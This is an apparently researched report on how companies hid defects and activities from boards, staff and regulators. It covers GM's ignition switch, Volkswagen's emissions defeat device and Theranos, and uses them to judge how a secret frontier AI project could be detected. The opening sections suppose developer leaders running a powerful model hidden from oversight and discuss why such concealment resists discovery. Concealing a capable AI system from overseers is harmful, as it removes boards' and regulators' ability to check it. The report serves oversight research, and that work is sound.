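# How companies hid projects and defects from their boards and staff, and what this implies for detecting a secret AI project

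## What it means to hide something inside a company

Corporate concealment means deliberately keeping a fact from people entitled to know it, such as a company's directors, employees, auditors or regulators. Volkswagen staff hid software that weakened the emission controls of diesel cars outside official tests. The leaders of Theranos, a blood-testing company, hid how little its device could do, and executives at the energy trader Enron hid debts and losses. *Secrecy at Work*, by Costas and Grey, starts from the philosopher Sissela Bok's view that concealment counts as secrecy only if somebody intends it. Much of what a board doesn't know isn't secret in this sense, because nobody hid the information and it was simply never pieced together.

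A developer of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, can use a model in-house without selling it, so customers may never see it. Some of the developer's leaders could in principle train or run such a model without telling the board, most of the staff or the authorities. They would then have a powerful tool that nobody else could check. There is no set of known secret AI projects to study, but companies that hid other things left court files and investigation reports. These are the nearest available evidence on how many people can keep such a secret, for how long, and who notices.

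### Who is supposed to know what

A large American company has one board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and oversees the executives who run the business. Most directors work there part-time and learn what they know of the company largely from the people they supervise. The courts of Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, therefore require directors to assure themselves that a reporting system will bring them the right information in time. *A Director's Duty of Oversight after Marchand in "Caremark" Case* (Markel, Morduchowitz and Catalano, 2022) traces this duty to the *Caremark* decision of 1996. Under *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors fail in it if they set up no reporting system, or if they set one up and consciously neglect to monitor it. Shareholders who sue on these grounds seldom win, and the *Caremark* court called the claim "possibly the most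 difficult theory in corporation law".

Executives, like directors, have a duty of oversight. In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), a suit over sexual harassment at the restaurant chain, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers must watch for signs of trouble in their own area and either deal with them or report them upward. The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he assumed the shareholders' unproven allegations were true. Directors may rely in good faith on an officer they have no reason to suspect, and a dishonest executive can take advantage of that.

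Under German law, a management board runs the company, and a separate supervisory board appoints, dismisses and oversees the managers. Daimler Truck explains in an account of its own structure that nobody may sit on both boards. The supervisory board also includes employee representatives, according to *The Governance System of Germany* (2026). The statute, which the law firm Rose & Partner quotes in *Information Rights and Duties of the Management Board and Supervisory Board*, requires management to report on planning, profitability, the course of business and any transaction that could significantly affect profits or liquidity.

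On paper, it is hard to hide things from a German supervisory board. Rose & Partner's *The Supervisory Board of the AG in Germany* explains that any single member can demand a report for the whole board, that management cannot refuse by citing trade secrets, and that the board may inspect the company's documents or send experts to do so. The *German Corporate Governance Code*, a set of principles and recommendations for companies, adds that employees should have a protected way to report suspected breaches of the law. It makes management responsible for keeping the supervisory board informed, but also requires the board to make sure it gets enough information. The weakness of these rules is that people rarely demand a document they don't suspect exists.

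External auditors, the outside accountants who examine a company's financial statements, have a narrow job. According to the SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, American securities law requires audit procedures designed to detect illegal acts that have a direct and material effect on the figures in the accounts. A carmaker's auditor therefore has little reason to inspect an ignition switch for defects.

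Even within the accounts, auditors are more likely to miss fraud by management than fraud by employees, warns IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), because managers can alter the records and override the controls that would catch anyone else. The American equivalent, PCAOB's *AS 2401*, describes how managers withhold evidence or forge documents, and auditors are not trained as experts in spotting forgeries. Several people inside the company may give the same false explanation, and an outside firm colluding with them may send the auditor a false confirmation. An auditor who has done everything properly can then find the false evidence persuasive.

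Companies also employ internal auditors, who test the company's controls, and compliance staff, who check that it obeys the law. Both depend on management for access, and usually for their pay and promotion. They are useful to an outsider partly because the outsider can compare their answers with other people's. The IAASB requires external auditors to investigate when managers, directors and internal auditors give inconsistent accounts.

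Finally, most of what regulators know comes from company reports and public complaints. American carmakers have five days to report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). General Motors took about twenty months to report one defect, according to federal prosecutors in New York in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (2015).

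### Three kinds of hidden fact

Who could find out depends on what the company is hiding. When a company sells a defective product, outsiders can examine the product. Anyone who buys a car, for example, can take it apart or measure its exhaust, and with enough cars on the road, someone eventually has a reason to do so.

When a company hides that it lacks a capability it claims to have, as Theranos did, a fair test could expose the people hiding it. They have to steer investors, business partners and their own staff away from such a test for as long as they keep making the claim.

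A real activity or liability, such as Enron's debts, is found in the company's own records and dealings. Outsiders have no product to examine, so they have to learn about it from the accounts, from leaks, or when a debt falls due.

A secret AI project would be a hidden activity of this last sort. In one respect it is the reverse of Theranos, because the company would be hiding a capability it had, and asking for a demonstration would not expose it. The project would still use computing power, electricity and the working hours of skilled people, which somebody has to account for. But unlike Enron's debts, a working model has no due date that could bring it to light.

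### Concealed, scattered, or never asked about

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small General Motors cars shows how hard it can be to tell concealment from confusion. The switch turned too easily. If it slipped out of "Run" while the car was moving, the engine stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the front airbags could fail to deploy in a crash. By September 2015, GM had acknowledged 15 deaths.

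GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. Valukas told a Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014) that GM's engineers knew about the stalls from the start of production but did not consider them a safety issue, because the people investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that a slipped switch also disabled the airbags. They kept debating whether a fix was worth its cost. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), an outside investigator named Young made the connection sooner, from a fatal crash, and a copy of his report was in GM's files in 2007. No engineer working on the switches reported seeing it until 2014.

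The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this condition "structural secrecy". She studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, and the NASA history volume *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* gives this as her term for the failure of communication between layers of the agency. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book, describes knowledge dispersed into silos, with a tendency toward secrecy inside each. In such an organisation, there may be no one who understands what remains hidden, even though hundreds of people work on parts of it. Leaders can also create this condition deliberately by giving each person only the information their task requires. This is called compartmentalization, and an engineer may be unable to tell it from ordinary bad communication.

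One act amid the confusion at GM was also deliberate. Valukas found that the engineer who had approved the weak switch, against GM's own specification, authorised a stiffer one in 2006 and left the part number unchanged. Investigators then spent years wondering why crash data differed so much before and after the 2008 model year if the part was the same. When GM's safety engineers asked him, he said he had never changed the switch. He misled his own company's investigators for about seven years, until an expert hired by a plaintiff's lawyer took switches apart and compared them in 2013.

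By the spring of 2012, however, supervisors and company lawyers knew about the link between the switch and the airbags, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, and staff kept the investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process. People in the company had by then connected the facts and only had to decide whom to tell.

Boards can also stay ignorant without anyone deceiving them. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which Markel and colleagues discuss at length, shareholders of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell alleged that its directors had no system for monitoring food safety and so did not receive official notices of deficiencies for several years before contaminated ice cream killed customers. In another Delaware case, in 2020, the plaintiffs alleged that directors received warnings about safety and compliance but ignored them. Both suits survived a motion to dismiss, which means only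 that the allegations, if true, would be enough to support a claim. The alleged failure in the 2020 case is more discouraging for anyone trying to detect a secret, because a better reporting system would not have fixed it.

### Four dates, and the gap between noticing and acting

Cases can be compared using four dates. The start is when the hidden practice began. The first internal objection is the earliest recorded date on which someone inside the company questioned it, and the first outside warning is when someone outside first had evidence that something was wrong. Exposure is when the hidden fact became public or the company admitted it to an authority. The duration of concealment is the time from start to exposure.

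These are less precise in practice than they sound. How long a company kept a secret depends on what one counts as the secret. GM's engineer approved the weak switch in 2002, and the company told NHTSA and the public about the airbags in February 2014, twelve years later. Counting from the disguised part change of 2006 gives eight years, and counting from the spring of 2012, when the concealment charged by prosecutors began, gives under two. The first internal objection is also hard to date, because engineers were arguing about the stalls by 2004, but those investigating the Cobalt didn't know about the approval that had caused them. Customers and reporters experienced the stalls in 2004 and 2005, but the first outside warning about the airbags came in 2007, five years before the period covered by the charges.

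A warning also has no effect until someone acts on it. In 2007 John Sprague, an engineer who worked with GM's liability defence team, began tracking airbag failures in the Cobalt and noticed a pattern. By 2011 outside lawyers had told GM that it might face punitive damages for leaving the problem unfixed for so long. GM did not recall the cars until 2014. Different people noticed the problem, reported it and acted on it, years apart. ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, offers one reason in its discussion of the case: junior lawyers stick to the normal chain of command unless they are nearly certain there is a problem. Most people who notice something never become whistleblowers, meaning insiders who report wrongdoing to someone able to act on it.

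### How far to trust each kind of source

Trial verdicts and facts a company has admitted to an authority carry the most weight. In its 2015 agreement with prosecutors, GM admitted that it had failed to disclose a safety defect to NHTSA and had misled consumers about it. The charge, a scheme to conceal material facts, is an allegation rather than a verdict, and prosecutors agreed to defer it for three years and then seek to dismiss it if GM kept to the agreement. The press release announcing the agreement also quotes officials saying that GM "actively concealed the truth". Their statement is easy to confuse with GM's admission, but it goes further than the admission as the release summarises it.

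Commissioned investigations come next. The investigators get access that no journalist gets, but they work for a client. The Valukas report found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up and cleared GM's chief executive and its general counsel, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014); GM dismissed 15 employees. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group with its own cause to argue, called the report in effect a corporate defence against criminal charges in its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014). It also accused Valukas of omitting material that showed senior management treating stalls as a safety defect. Valukas told senators that it was for officials, judges and juries to decide who was credible and who was culpable. Such a report is good evidence of which documents existed and who received them, but weaker evidence of who was to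 blame.

Independent official inquiries also make mistakes, mostly because of hindsight. Vaughan told Times Higher Education, in *Risk in the rules*, that the presidential commission on Challenger mistook managers' decisions for rule violations when they were entirely consistent with NASA's rules.

Testimony by individuals ranks below the investigations, which can at least check witnesses against one another and against the documents. Witnesses usually have a job, a reputation or their liberty at stake. Press accounts vary widely in reliability, and those based on anonymous sources rank lowest. Huddleston (2014), in *GM board launches formal probe after recall debacle*, cited a *Wall Street Journal* report in which one unnamed person said that GM's directors had never received the internal reports on the switch. That may well be right, but readers cannot check it, and what the board knew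 is the most important question here.

### The cases nobody found

The record contains only concealments that came out. Those that succeeded left no trial or report, so economists can estimate their number only indirectly. Studying only the exposed cases can also make concealments seem much shorter than they are. Suppose that a hundred companies start hiding something on the same day, and that the detection rate, the chance that a concealment still running comes to light within the year, is one in ten. After five years, about 41 have come out, having lasted just under three years on average. Someone who studied only those cases would conclude that corporate secrets last about three years, when the true average in this example is ten.

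The record is also misleading about what causes exposure. Every exposed case has somebody who exposed it, so readers may conclude that there is always a conscientious engineer or an outsider who takes measurements. Perhaps the concealments that lasted were the ones without such a person. Investigators are drawn to cases in which people died or investors lost fortunes, while a practice that did no visible harm may end undiscovered when the people responsible retire. The record also lacks secrets that a manager discovered in the first month and quietly shut down. Their absence biases it in the opposite direction, by making detection look harder than it is, but nobody knows by how much.

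Exposed cases can still show what is possible. If a group of people kept a secret from their board for six years, then such a secret can last at least six years. But we can't work out from exposed cases how often this happens, however many we collect.

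## Volkswagen: engineers who objected and a test that outsiders ran

In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty in the United States to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars by means of false statements. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the company includes a thirty-page Statement of Facts, which Volkswagen accepted as true and promised not to contradict in any later proceeding. That promise binds only the company. None of the six managers whom the Statement calls Supervisors A to F signed it. The Statement also leaves out some of what Volkswagen and the prosecutors knew.

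Volkswagen admitted that from about May 2006 to November 2015 these six and other employees agreed to deceive American regulators and customers about the emissions of roughly 585,000 diesel cars. It also admitted that all six knew, while they worked on the cars, that software was disguising the results of official tests.

### How the software recognised a test

Nobody may sell a new car in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To get one, a manufacturer submits the results of a laboratory test and describes every device that changes how the car's emission controls work. During the test, the car runs on a dynamometer, a stand that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. It follows a published sequence of speeds called a drive cycle. California's regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), approves cars separately for sale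 in that state.

Because the drive cycles were public, engineers could write software that recognised them. When a car followed one, its emission controls worked well enough to meet the American limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants. At other times the software turned the controls down, and the car emitted far more, sometimes 35 times the limit. American law calls such software a defeat device if it weakens the controls in normal driving without a good reason, such as protecting the engine from damage. The EPA does not certify cars with one. Repeating the official test, however carefully, would have produced the same false result.

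The motive was commercial. Supervisors B, C and F had realised that they could not design a diesel engine that met the stricter limits due in 2007 and still attracted enough American buyers. Cars with the larger 3.0-litre engine from Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi cleaned their exhaust with AdBlue, a solution of urea and water. Using enough of it would have meant a bigger tank, a smaller boot and more frequent services, so Audi's engineers had the software inject less of it on the road. wallstreet-online's *Urteil gegen Ex-Audi-Chef ist rechtskräftig*, an account of a later Munich judgment, attributes the shortage of tank space to a miscalculation by the group's technicians. The developers were short of time, and a head of department asked his staff for "intelligent solutions".

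### Objections in the engine department, 2006 and 2007

Volkswagen's engineers had borrowed the idea from Audi, and the first recorded warning came almost at once. On 17 May 2006, one of them described the Audi software in an email to colleagues in the department that developed engines for the Volkswagen brand. The engineer wrote that the "acoustic function", as they called it, was nearly always active in the data for US'07, the company's name for its American diesel project. The engineer warned that it was pure cycle-beating and "can like this absolutely not be used". The words "like this" leave some doubt about whether the engineer objected to cheating itself or only to a form of it that regulators would easily spot.

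In the autumn of 2006, lower-level engineers questioned whether it was proper to design such software. Their supervisors backed them, and they took the matter to Supervisor B, who ran the brand's engine development. In about November, employees briefed him on what the software was for and how it worked. He decided to continue and told the people in the room, in substance, not to get caught. After hearing this, they could hardly have thought the software was an ordinary technical setting.

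Technical problems kept the argument going through 2007. On 5 October Supervisor C chaired what the Statement of Facts describes as a contentious meeting of the team responsible for meeting the emission limits. He knew that the cars could pass American tests only with the defeat device, and he authorised Supervisor F to go ahead. Six weeks later Supervisor C emailed colleagues photographs of himself with the governor of California, taken at an event where he promoted the cars as "green diesel".

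Unlike the General Motors engineers, who investigated the ignition-switch stalls without connecting them to the airbags, Volkswagen's engineers understood the whole problem and reported it upward within months. But the managers they told were responsible for getting the engine to market and had the most to lose if the project stopped. The Statement does not record anyone taking an objection to a compliance officer, a board member or an authority in these years.

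At the trial in Germany, the participants disagreed about these conversations. Deutsche Wirtschaftsnachrichten's *Urteile im VW-Skandal* reports that engineers told the court they had warned of the consequences, while their bosses maintained that illegal conduct had never come up. About 150 witnesses testified. Volkswagen's admission supports the engineers, at least about the meeting with Supervisor B, but the company was not neutral and had by then dismissed or disciplined several of the people involved.

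### A supplier that knew

IAV, an engineering company in Berlin, helped Volkswagen build the software. Volkswagen owned half of IAV and was its largest customer. In its *Plea Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice, IAV admitted that it had taken part in the conspiracy from at least May 2006. In November of that year, a Volkswagen employee asked an IAV engineer for help with the defeat device. The engineer agreed, and on 10 November prepared the documentation for the change that turned the acoustic function into the defeat device.

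Engineers from both companies still spent two days in February 2007 discussing whether they could solve the problem honestly. They also drove test cars in California and elsewhere in the United States to check that the software worked, and one IAV engineer emailed a Volkswagen manager in Germany about faults in it. Staff at the two companies called the function "acoustic function" and "switch logic", which would have meant little to someone who found them in a file, but they also wrote "cycle beating".

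By 2008 at the latest, an IAV manager knew what the software was for. His employees gave him a detailed presentation on it, and he took the presentation to a meeting with a Volkswagen manager, who approved the software's use. The IAV manager then told his staff to send Volkswagen's requests about the defeat device through him. Such an order limits how many people know about a project, though a manager might also give it to keep control of an important customer's work.

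IAV therefore had people who understood the secret, and documents that proved it, for about seven years before the exposure. It did not come forward in time, and prosecutors counted this against it when they set its fine at $35 million. Although IAV was legally a separate company, it had little reason to report Volkswagen, which was its main customer and owned half of it.

### The repair that brought in more people

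In about 2012, parts in some cars began to fail on American roads. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the defeat device was keeping the cars in test mode during ordinary driving. The cars weren't designed to run in that mode for long, and it put too much stress on the exhaust system.

To get the failures fixed, the engineers had to explain the cause to people higher up. In July 2012 they met separately with Supervisor A, who then ran the brand's engine development, and Supervisor E, who was responsible for quality management and product safety. They brought a document that illustrated how the software worked. According to the Statement, each supervisor understood what he was hearing, encouraged the engineers to keep hiding it, and told them to destroy the document. Supervisor E's part is more worrying for anyone designing internal controls, because he was outside the engineers' department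 and his job included dealing with safety and quality problems in cars already in production.

The engineers then solved the problem by making the defeat device more precise. The cars would start in road mode and change to test mode only when the software detected a test. The engineers added a check for steering wheel movement, because nobody turns the wheel when a car is on a dynamometer. Some employees again voiced concern and asked Supervisor A to decide whether to use the new function. He authorised it in about April 2013.

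When engineers asked for a decision, the cars had already been on sale for four years. An engineer who got a superior's approval could at least say later that somebody else had given the order, even if asking seems a weak objection. Volkswagen put the function into new cars and added it to older ones during maintenance. Employees told customers and regulators that this update, made in about 2014, would improve the cars.

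The group that knew had to grow after 2006. Volkswagen launched a second generation of the engine in about 2011, it had to certify the cars again for each model year, and after the failures of 2012 the engineers had to brief managers who had not worked on the original design. Somebody could have stopped at each of these points, but by the company's own account nobody did.

### The road tests and the regulators' questions

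Outsiders first found evidence by measuring cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University's Center for Alternative Fuels, Engines and Emissions to compare diesel cars' emissions in ordinary driving with their emissions in the official test. The researchers tested three cars on the road with portable equipment. Two were Volkswagens with the 2.0-litre engine, and these emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Some Volkswagen employees learned of the results in about March 2014.

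This test succeeded because the software's designers could not control the test conditions. It also required no cooperation from Volkswagen, because the cars were on public sale. But Volkswagen had been selling them since 2009, so anyone with the right equipment could have made the same measurements for about five years before the results reached the company.

The researchers had found a discrepancy but didn't know its cause, which could have been a faulty part or an unusual driving style. Volkswagen's staff used this uncertainty for the next year and a half. Engineers formed a task force to prepare answers for the regulators. On 28 April 2014, the task force presented the findings to Supervisor E, with an estimate of the fines per car that Volkswagen might face if regulators discovered the defeat device. Supervisors A, D and E, with others, decided to keep hiding the defeat device while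 appearing to cooperate. In May, when a subordinate emailed Supervisor D about the risks, he replied that he was in direct touch with the head of quality management and asked the employee to "please treat confidentially" the issue.

CARB, working with the EPA, asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions and tested cars itself. On 1 October 2014, employees gave CARB several false explanations, including driving patterns and technical faults. The company offered software and hardware repairs that did not address the real cause. Volkswagen could have kept giving evasive answers for much longer if the regulators had only been able to ask questions. But it needed a certificate to sell each new model year's cars, and the regulators threatened to refuse one for the 2016 cars.

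The same threat failed against Audi. On 27 January 2015 CARB told Volkswagen that it would not approve the 3.0-litre cars for 2016 until Audi confirmed that they did not have the problem found in the smaller engine. Audi employees falsely confirmed this on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. CARB had used its power to demand a statement from the company rather than a test that the company could not influence.

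### The script, and the employee who departed from it

By the summer of 2015, Volkswagen urgently needed approval for its 2016 cars. On 27 July, employees briefed supervisors, including Supervisors A and D, on the situation in the United States. On 5 August, two employees met a CARB official in Traverse City, Michigan, and again said nothing about the defeat device. On 18 August, Supervisors A and D approved a script for a meeting with CARB the next day in El Monte, California. The script was meant to win approval for the new cars without revealing the defeat device.

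At that meeting, on 19 August, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed by explaining that some of the 2.0-litre cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer and on the road. This showed the regulators that Volkswagen had evaded their tests. The Statement of Facts does not name the employee. Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, reports that a German judge later described a convicted former manager, Thorsten D., as the first person to admit the defeat device to American authorities. He may have been the employee at the meeting, but the two accounts do not establish it. If he was, the person who ended the concealment had taken part in it.

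On 3 September Supervisor D formally admitted the defeat device to CARB and the EPA, while giving the false impression that he had only just learned of it. The EPA made the matter public on 18 September. Even with this secret exposed and regulators already examining its cars, the company did not volunteer a closely related one. On 2 November the EPA accused the group of using a defeat device in the 3.0-litre cars as well, and Volkswagen denied it the same day. On 19 November Audi's representatives admitted to three undisclosed devices and conceded, under questioning, that one of them was a defeat device. They did not concede until July 2016 that elements of the other two were also defeat devices.

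### What employees destroyed

Once Volkswagen prepared to confess, some of its staff began to destroy evidence. Lawyers at the American subsidiary had drafted a litigation hold, which is an instruction to preserve documents that a court may need. On 26 August 2015 they sent it to Attorney A, an in-house lawyer at headquarters in Wolfsburg. The next day he told several engineers that a hold was imminent and that they should check their documents. More than one of them took this as advice to delete documents. He repeated the remark at a meeting on 31 August. The hold took effect at headquarters on 1 September, five days after he first told the engineers about it.

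At least two Volkswagen employees then asked their counterparts at a Berlin supplier to delete documents too. The Statement calls the supplier Company A, but its description matches IAV. On 3 September, the day of the formal admission, Supervisor A had a hard drive containing supervisors' emails fetched from Supervisor D's office, and later asked his own assistant to throw it away. On 15 September, Attorney A addressed a meeting of 30 to 40 employees. When someone asked what to do with new documents that might harm the company, Attorney A suggested keeping new data on USB drives and saving only final versions on the company's system, and only if necessary.

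About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents. The company later recovered many of them and reported the deletions to prosecutors itself. Forty is the best admitted figure for how many people thought they had something to fear, but it is only a rough guide to how many understood the software. Some may have deleted documents on what they took to be a lawyer's advice without knowing exactly why, and others who knew everything may have deleted nothing.

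### How long it took

For the 2.0-litre cars, the Statement allows fairly exact dates.

| Event | Date | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the conspiracy | May 2006 | |
| First internal objection (the email) | 17 May 2006 | less than a month |
| First outside warning (the road tests) | about March 2014 | 7 years 10 months |
| Exposure (formal admission to regulators) | 3 September 2015 | 9 years 4 months |

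Outsiders noticed something wrong almost eight years after insiders did, and then took about eighteen months to obtain an admission. If the email was only a technical caution, the first objection could be dated to the autumn of 2006, but this moves the date by half a year at most. Counting from 2009 makes a larger difference. Regulators had no American customers' cars to test until sales began that year, and the concealment lasted between five and a half and seven years from then. For the 3.0-litre engine, wallstreet-online's account of the Munich judgment says defeat devices were installed from 2008, about seven years before Audi's first admission.

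### The verdicts of May 2025 and the identity of Supervisor A

The Braunschweig Regional Court in Germany convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud on 26 May 2025, after 175 days of hearings over nearly four years. Jens Hadler, who led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, received four and a half years in prison, more than prosecutors had asked for. Hanno Jelden, the former head of drive electronics, received two years and seven months. The court gave suspended sentences to Heinz-Jakob Neusser, former head of development for the Volkswagen brand, and Thorsten D., a former department head.

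Claims Journal reports that the presiding judge, Christian Schütz, said Jelden and two other men made the key decision to go ahead at a meeting in 2006. Schütz judged Hadler most severely because Hadler could easily have stopped the scheme and his superiors listened to him. The judge put the damage at about €2.1 billion. All four men appealed, so the convictions are not final.

According to *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, Schütz did not think that these four bore the responsibility alone. He described a division of labour in a very hierarchical system and said that some people with key roles had never faced charges. The American case has a similar gap. On the day of Volkswagen's plea, prosecutors announced an indictment of six managers and employees, but none of the posts they listed matches that of Supervisor B, who had told his staff not to get caught.

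Two of those six, however, appear to be Supervisors A and E. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, lists Neusser as head of engine development from October 2011 to July 2013 and then as head of development for the brand until September 2015. The Statement gives the same posts and dates for Supervisor A. Both documents also describe the July 2012 briefings. The Statement lists Supervisors A and E as the people the engineers met, and the press release names Neusser and Bernd Gottweis, a quality management supervisor, so Supervisor A is almost certainly Neusser.

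If Neusser is Supervisor A, the accounts conflict over when he learned of the defeat device. Volkswagen has admitted that engineers explained it to Supervisor A in July 2012. Schütz found that Neusser learned of the rigging only in 2013, when engineers told him about a further feature they planned to add. That fits the steering-wheel function, which Supervisor A approved in about April 2013.

Volkswagen's admission does not bind Neusser, who had no part in negotiating it, and the American charges against him remain accusations. He could contest the evidence in Braunschweig, so the court's date deserves more weight as a finding about him. That date is still open to some doubt, because Schütz complained that some witnesses had deliberately given false or vague answers and that one had lied shamelessly to the court. The nine-month difference matters less for understanding how the secret lasted.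 Whichever date is right, engineers told a manager who had the power to stop the practice, and he let it continue for at least two more years.

### How far up the knowledge went

Volkswagen's admission does not extend to the directors of its parent company, Volkswagen AG. The Statement defines its "supervisors" as senior employees below that company's management board, and gives no account of what that board or the supervisory board knew. This does not clear the directors, because the parties left out some facts and the investigation of individuals was still open. Volkswagen also faced claims from its investors, which gave it good reason to prefer an account that stopped below the management board. Neusser sat on the board of the Volkswagen brand, a unit within the group, and not on the parent company's management board.

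German press reports described the software as an "open secret" in the engine development department. This is believable, because the admitted facts show that Supervisors B and C discussed the software in meetings and that dozens of people later destroyed documents. Volkswagen told prosecutors that it had dismissed six people, suspended eight and disciplined three more for taking part or failing to supervise those who did. But staff can discuss something freely within a department without anyone telling the board, so the press reports are weak evidence that the directors knew.

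The most serious claims concern Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive, who resigned within days of the exposure. *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) reports that prosecutors alleged in court that he knew of the illegal software as early as May 2014. Winterkorn admits knowing about it only from a later date. During the few days of his own trial, he rejected all criminal responsibility, according to inSüdthüringen's *Neuer Dieselprozess*. The four managers tried in Braunschweig repeatedly blamed him, but they had an obvious interest in doing so.

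It is plausible that Winterkorn learned of the defeat device in May 2014, because Supervisors A, D and E were discussing the road tests and possible fines that spring. Their discussions do not show that anyone told him about the device. If prosecutors are right about May 2014 and he knew nothing earlier, employees had kept the software from their chief executive for about eight years. He would have learned of it through the outside test, after several rounds of internal objections had failed to reach him.

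Prosecutors charged Herbert Diess, then Volkswagen's chief executive, and Hans Dieter Pötsch, chairman of the supervisory board, with knowing about the manipulation in the United States and not telling shareholders early enough. Auto-Medienportal's *Diess und Pötsch sollen jeweils 4,5 Millionen Euro zahlen* reports Volkswagen's position that it informed investors in time and that the scale of the affair became clear only gradually. The case ended in 2020 with each man paying €4.5 million, so no court decided whether the accusation was true.

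The company also settled with two former leaders in 2021. Winterkorn agreed to pay it €11.2 million and Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, agreed to pay €4.1 million, but neither settlement establishes what the men knew. According to Insurance Journal's *Volkswagen Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025), Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that the shareholders' approval of the settlements might be void, because Volkswagen had not let them ask about the two men's assets. The court sent that part of the case back to a lower court.

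In June 2023 a Munich court convicted Stadler of fraud, gave him a suspended sentence of one year and nine months, and ordered him to pay €1.1 million. He was the first former member of Volkswagen's board to receive such a sentence, according to ThePrint's *Audi ex-CEO Rupert Stadler becomes first Volkswagen board member sentenced*. The court also convicted an engineer and Wolfgang Hatz, a former head of engine development at Audi who later joined Porsche's board. All three appealed, although they had confessed. The judgment became final when the Federal Court of Justice rejected their appeals, a decision it announced in December 2025.

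The Munich judges found that Stadler had not ordered the manipulation but had stopped the sale of the cars far too late. *Ex-Audi CEO Stadler Admits Role In Emissions Scandal For Plea Agreement* (Webb, 2023) reports that he maintained, in the statement accompanying his confession, that he had not known the cars were manipulated. The conviction is therefore firm evidence that a top manager failed to act, but not that the engineers had told him about the manipulation from the beginning.

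### The trials still open

When the Braunschweig court gave its verdict in May 2025, it had four more trials to hold, with 31 defendants. The first opened in November 2025 against four men and a woman. Prosecutors accuse them of fraud, tax evasion and criminal advertising, according to Volksstimme's *Neuer Betrugsprozess zur VW-Dieselaffäre beginnt*. Another began on 14 April 2026 against five people, including one from a supplier, on charges that include aiding commercial fraud, as Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Prozess um VW-Dieselaffäre gegen fünf Angeklagte eröffnet* (2026) reports. cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten* adds that prosecutors believe these defendants wanted to raise the company's profits and so their own salaries and bonuses.

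The last of the Volkswagen diesel trials has also begun, more than eleven years after the defeat device was exposed, and the court is now hearing four cases in parallel. dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* reports that the six defendants all held leading positions at Volkswagen. Prosecutors accuse them of knowing about the defeat device and failing to stop the production and sale of the cars. At the opening, lawyers for two of them rejected the charges and criticized the delay, since the indictment dates from 2021. The court has planned more than 150 hearing days, until December 2028. Prosecutors are also pursuing more than 30 people they suspect of giving false testimony in the earlier hearings. All the defendants in the open trials are presumed innocent.

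Winterkorn's own case has barely started. His trial opened in 2024 and stopped after a few days. Prosecutors had charged him in 2019 with four managers who were later convicted, but the court separated his case in 2021 because of his health. Prosecutors also charged him with market manipulation, alleging that he failed to tell investors about the defeat device. The court provisionally dropped that charge in January 2021 and revived it in December 2023, according to DW's *VW's Dieselgate* (2023).

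On 1 July 2025 the court suspended the trial because Winterkorn, then 78, was not well enough to take part. The Week's *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn* (2025) reports that the judges called his condition a temporary impediment and that an expert would continue to review it. The case was still suspended when the last of the Braunschweig trials opened, and it had no date to resume. He too is presumed innocent, and no court has ruled on when he learned of the software.

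## Theranos: a divided workforce and a board that did not ask

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, as a college student, and ran it until 2018. She claimed that the company had built a small machine that could run any ordinary blood test on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, while conventional laboratories need a vial from a vein. Her romantic partner, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, joined in 2009 and later became president and chief operating officer. Theranos raised $945 million and reached a valuation of $9 billion, according to *Elizabeth Holmes asks President Donald Trump to let her out of prison* (Duffy and Gold, 2026).

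Holmes's and Balwani's convictions have been upheld on appeal, while the Braunschweig convictions of Volkswagen's managers are still under appeal. Two documents set out the Theranos trial evidence in detail. One is the *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), which the U.S. Attorney's Office in San Francisco wrote to defend Holmes's conviction. Its tone is one-sided, but it cites sworn testimony and the defendants' own messages. The other is Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's ruling for the appeals court, the amended text of which appears in the *Appendix* (2026) to Balwani's petition to the Supreme Court.

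### What the machine could do

In March 2018 the SEC, the American securities regulator, alleged that Theranos's own analyzer performed only about 12 of the more than 200 tests on the company's published menu (SEC 2018). The trials confirmed this. Nguyen writes that Theranos developed 300 assays, or test procedures, for small blood samples but ran only 12 of them on the Edison, the one device of its own that it used on patients. Holmes told investors that the company was also using a newer machine, the minilab, on patients, but it never did.

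Theranos ran everything else on analyzers from other manufacturers. It modified some of these to take fingertip samples and used the rest unmodified, with blood drawn from the arm. Walgreens, its pharmacy partner, could therefore see part of the problem in its own shops. Theranos kept promising that fewer than 10% of customers would need a needle in the arm, but the share never fell below 40%.

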